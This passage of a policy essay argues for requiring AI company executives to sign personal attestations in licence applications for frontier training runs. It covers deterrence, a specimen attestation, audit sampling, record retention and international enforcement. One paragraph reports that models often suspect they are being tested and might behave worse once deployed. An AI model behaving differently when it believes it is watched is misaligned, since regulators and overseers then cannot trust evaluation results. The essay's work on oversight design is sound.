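| Safety incidents | Yes, in state laws | Only those that staff noticed | Partly, by searching logs | Yes, if the company had a record of it |
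| Controls | Few agreed ones | Whether they exist, but not fully whether they work | Yes, by inspection or a trial attack | Yes, if the description is specific |
| The run will be safe | No | No | No, though others can criticise the reasoning | Only if she privately believed otherwise |

Even where a statement is provably false, a criminal court would still have to decide what the signer knew.

### Few companies, and people who can be named

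The SEC receives reports from thousands of companies and seldom investigates a certification. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of US firms building frontier systems at five to ten. Ball argues that this makes frontier development fairly easy for regulators to follow without a huge increase in government staff. An agency with 60 inspectors could assign six to each of ten companies. This closer scrutiny is a major advantage over financial reporting, because people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment.

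It should also be easier to identify who made the decision at an AI company than at a bank, where a wrong capital figure may come from a contractor no executive has met. A training run can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so somebody senior has to approve it.

AI companies benefit from a good reputation because they compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety, and for business customers who trust them with confidential data. A company whose chief executive was caught lying in a licence application might lose both. This deterrent is plausible but untested, and customers may well stay with the company that has the best model.

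The most persuasive reason to require a signature is that it would help bad news reach senior executives. One example is the developer that published an old block rate after retraining its model. If its chief executive had been required to name the version tested, she would have had a reason to ask about it, and the safety team would have had a scheduled opportunity to tell her that the rate predated the retraining. This effect doesn't depend on prosecutions, but the executive has to believe that somebody might check.

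### Tests that models recognise, and founders nobody can fire

Critics can reasonably object that AI has no equivalent of accounting rules. *AI Governance at the Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compared five US proposals and found no consensus on which techniques best reduce the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, concluded that most of what the proposal needed to work did not yet exist, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments. Without agreed rules, executives can't defend an honest attestation by showing that they followed them, and they can mislead by choosing convenient definitions.

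This is a good reason to limit what executives sign, but not to give up on signatures. A company can count the tests it ran without a theory of AI safety. Courts can also judge carelessness without a written standard. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not having working radios that would have warned its crews of a storm, although few tug operators supplied them. A regulator with a "reasonable steps" test could use similar reasoning against, for example, a developer that skipped an obvious and cheap check. That reasoning would be of little use to a prosecutor who has to prove a deliberate lie.

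Test results are hard to interpret because models often suspect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. A model that behaves well in a test might behave worse in use. The developer could report how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a test, so that a regulator could give those results less weight, but a model might suspect a test without writing it down. This problem has no complete solution, so an attestation could contain only true statements and still mislead the regulator about what the model would do.

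Executives could also gain far more from a misstatement than they would lose in fines. Suppose a founder owns 3% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a false application gets a training run approved three months sooner, raising the share price by 1%. The founder gains $300 million. Boeing's former chief executive paid $1 million over misleading safety claims. Anthropic (2026) proposes penalties that rise with a developer's worldwide revenue, but the company would pay them. If it were fined $1 billion, the founder's share of the loss would be $30 million.

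Personal fines therefore can't be the main deterrent. A prison sentence for a deliberate lie might be, or a ban from running any licensed developer. Revoking the company's licence would remove the gain. But a government that depends on the company for defence work, or sees it as a national champion, may hesitate to stop the company's most important project because of a false statement about an old model.

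Founders who control their boards have no reason to fear dismissal, which is a bigger threat to most chief executives than prosecution. A regulator's ban would still deter them, because it does not require the board's consent.

A company might also get its head of safety to sign in place of the chief executive. The head of safety probably knows the test results best but may not be able to delay the training run. The law should therefore require the chief executive to sign for the whole application and the head of safety to sign only for the tests. The chief executive would still have to do more than collect other people's assurances, as TSB's failed IT migration showed.

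### Who has proposed it

The most direct proposal, the preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), would subject AI developers to personal certification, independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. It would also forbid companies to shift blame onto an AI system by treating it as a legal person. The preprint compares AI companies that report on their own safety to companies before the Enron scandal, and much of its argument is about chatbots that have harmed users.

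Other proposals name an officer but don't make that officer sign. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would have each developer identify the officer primarily accountable for carrying out its safety framework. The company would certify its compliance every year and pay a civil penalty for a material misrepresentation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also proposes a named officer. It adapts the SEC's quarterly reports and event notices to the automation of AI research, with penalties for knowingly false statements. Neither proposal sets a penalty for the named officer or requires that officer to be the chief executive. Anthropic has an interest in keeping its executives' liability low, although naming an officer goes beyond what the state laws require.

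Ball proposes rewarding the company instead of threatening an individual. Developers could choose to have private bodies, licensed by the government, certify whether they met a high standard of care. In return, they would gain protection from lawsuits over what users did with their models. This could be combined with signed attestations, since a developer that wanted the protection would have to tell the private body about its safeguards, and an executive could sign for that information.

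The British debate has been about banks that use AI, not companies that build it. The FCA and PRA asked some years ago whether AI should have its own prescribed responsibility under the senior managers regime, and the feedback was against it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability*. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a parliamentary committee has since asked the FCA for guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. Neither the prescribed responsibility nor the guidance would make an AI developer's executives responsible for a training run.

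The strongest opposition to requiring officers' signatures came in 2024, when investors and founders attacked the perjury clause in California's SB 1047. Most policy papers since then seem to omit personal signatures without arguing against them.

### A specimen attestation

A chief executive could sign something like this with the hypothetical application:

> I am the chief executive of [company], and I make this statement personally and on the company's behalf. The figures in Schedule A match the company's records, and I have had them checked. The schedule gives the computing power used for our last model, every test for dangerous capabilities that we ran on it, the version tested, and every safety incident I know of. In the past 30 days I asked each person in Schedule B, in writing, whether this application is wrong or leaves out anything important. I have read their replies, which are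 attached. Schedule C contains every unresolved objection to this run that those people or our outside evaluators asked me to include, in their own words. I believe that the safeguards in Schedule D are adequate for this run. The schedule gives my reasons and lists what we do not understand. If I learn that any of this was wrong, or has become misleading, I will tell the regulator within four working days. The person named beside each part of the application is responsible for it and has signed it. I remain responsible for the whole.

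The opening sentences prevent the executive from signing only in an official capacity, as Zuckerberg does for Facebook.

Clause 1 contains a knowledge qualifier for incidents but not for the other figures, because the company creates the records of its own tests and computing power. If a model has a 20% chance of passing a test on each attempt, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A developer that reported only the pass would mislead the regulator without inventing a number. Because the clause says "every", the developer would also have to list the other nine attempts in the schedule.

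Clause 2 addresses executives who avoid learning about problems. It requires the executive to ask named people a question and attach their answers, so she can't later claim that nobody warned her if somebody did. It also commits her to a specific act, and promises of that kind worked best in the experiments on honesty oaths. The regulator should decide which posts appear in Schedule B, including the heads of safety and security and the people who ran the tests, because a company could otherwise leave out its most worried employee.

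The disagreements in clause 3 may be the most useful part for the regulator, and the most likely to backfire. An executive could press staff to withdraw their objections, or staff could stop raising them for fear of delaying the company's biggest project. After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that had admitted to weak controls fared worse than those that had kept quiet. ARI's blueprint rules out penalising a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, which helps, but an executive who loses a licence because of an honest Schedule C will feel punished anyway. To reduce the problem, the regulator could normally respond to an objection by requiring extra tests or a smaller first stage of training, and refuse the licence only in serious cases.

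Clause 4 is an opinion, and it is useful mainly because the executive has to give reasons for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies increasingly use AI to write safety documents, so a well-argued document no longer shows that anyone understands the argument. The paper proposes a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision and lists what she does not understand. She would support the claim by showing that she can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it.

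Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but have not tried them on anyone. A regulator could start with an hour's interview to find out, before the run began, whether the chief executive could explain why the safeguards should work. A prosecution comes years after the run.

The duty to correct in clause 5 would have covered incidents like those Anthropic found in its later review. The four-day limit comes from ARI's blueprint, which would also protect a developer that finds and corrects its own errors in good faith. Without that protection, an executive who discovered a mistake would have a reason to hide it. However, the four days begin only when the executive learns of the problem, so her staff could postpone the deadline by telling her late. The people named in clause 6 should therefore have the same duty and be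 able to report directly to the regulator.

Clause 6 borrows from the UK's statements of responsibilities. The head of computing might be responsible for the operations figure, the head of safety for the tests, and the head of security for protection against theft. If the number of tests turned out to be wrong, an investigator would know whom to ask first.

The penalties should differ by clause. A deliberate or reckless falsehood in clauses 1, 2, 3 or 5 could be a crime, and a careless one could lead to a fine or a ban. For clause 4, only an insincere or misleading statement should be punishable. An executive who gave her honest reasons but was wrong about the future would not be punished for signing, although the company could still be liable for any harm.

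### Auditors, records and whistleblowers

An attestation that nobody checks would be little better than a pledge, and Brundage (2026) observes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. A regulator or outside auditor could check an attestation without repeating every test. If a developer has misreported 10 of its 400 tests, an auditor who repeats 20 chosen at random has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and an auditor who repeats 80 has about a 90% chance. The developer must not know in advance which tests the auditor will choose. Some results will also vary by chance, so a small difference between the original and repeated results would not prove that the developer lied.

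Anthropic would give outside evaluators the unredacted risk report and access to the company's most capable models, and let them publish their disagreements. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, it suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. ARI would start with government examiners, because no healthy market in private verifiers exists yet, and have a permanent team examine each developer, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. For licences, starting with government examiners seems better, because a government that has to approve or refuse a run needs its own staff who can tell whether a private evaluator did a good job. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report, likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers' claims.

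The auditor can only compare the attestation with records that still exist. The FRONTIER Act's July text would make developers keep the full audit report, but not the original test logs, while a model is in use and for five years afterwards. ARI would penalise developers that failed to keep required records. Since the British cases against bank executives took five to seven years, ten years would be a sensible minimum retention period for logs, test results and the replies to clause 2.

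Some false statements will leave no trace in the logs, for example if a manager told staff not to run a test that would probably have gone badly. Employees would be the witnesses in such cases. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal channels, forbid retaliation against people who report in good faith, and ban contracts that restrict such reports. Attestations would make these channels more useful, because an employee who sees a signed statement that every test is in Schedule A can report a missing test to the regulator without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

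### If the licence came from an international body

An international licensing body could refuse an application but could not prosecute the person who lied in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly can inspect nuclear sites and report violations but cannot put anyone on trial. Punishment would depend on the national law of the licensing body's members.

The US offence of making false statements to the government may not cover a false application sent directly to an international body, because it applies to matters within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government. The simplest solution is for each developer to apply through its national regulator, which would forward the application. Any false statement would then be made to the developer's own government. The treaty could also require every member to make lying to the body a crime.

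An international agreement on signed attestations would also have to settle who prosecutes. A company might have its headquarters in one country and its data centre in another, while the executive who signed lives in a third. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so executives could take refuge in a member country with weak laws. A government might also decline to prosecute the head of an AI developer if it wanted that developer to outcompete its rivals.

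The body could still publish the false statement, suspend the licence and refuse any further application signed by the same person, all without going to court. But these sanctions would deter an executive only if the member states were willing to stop a company from training without a licence.
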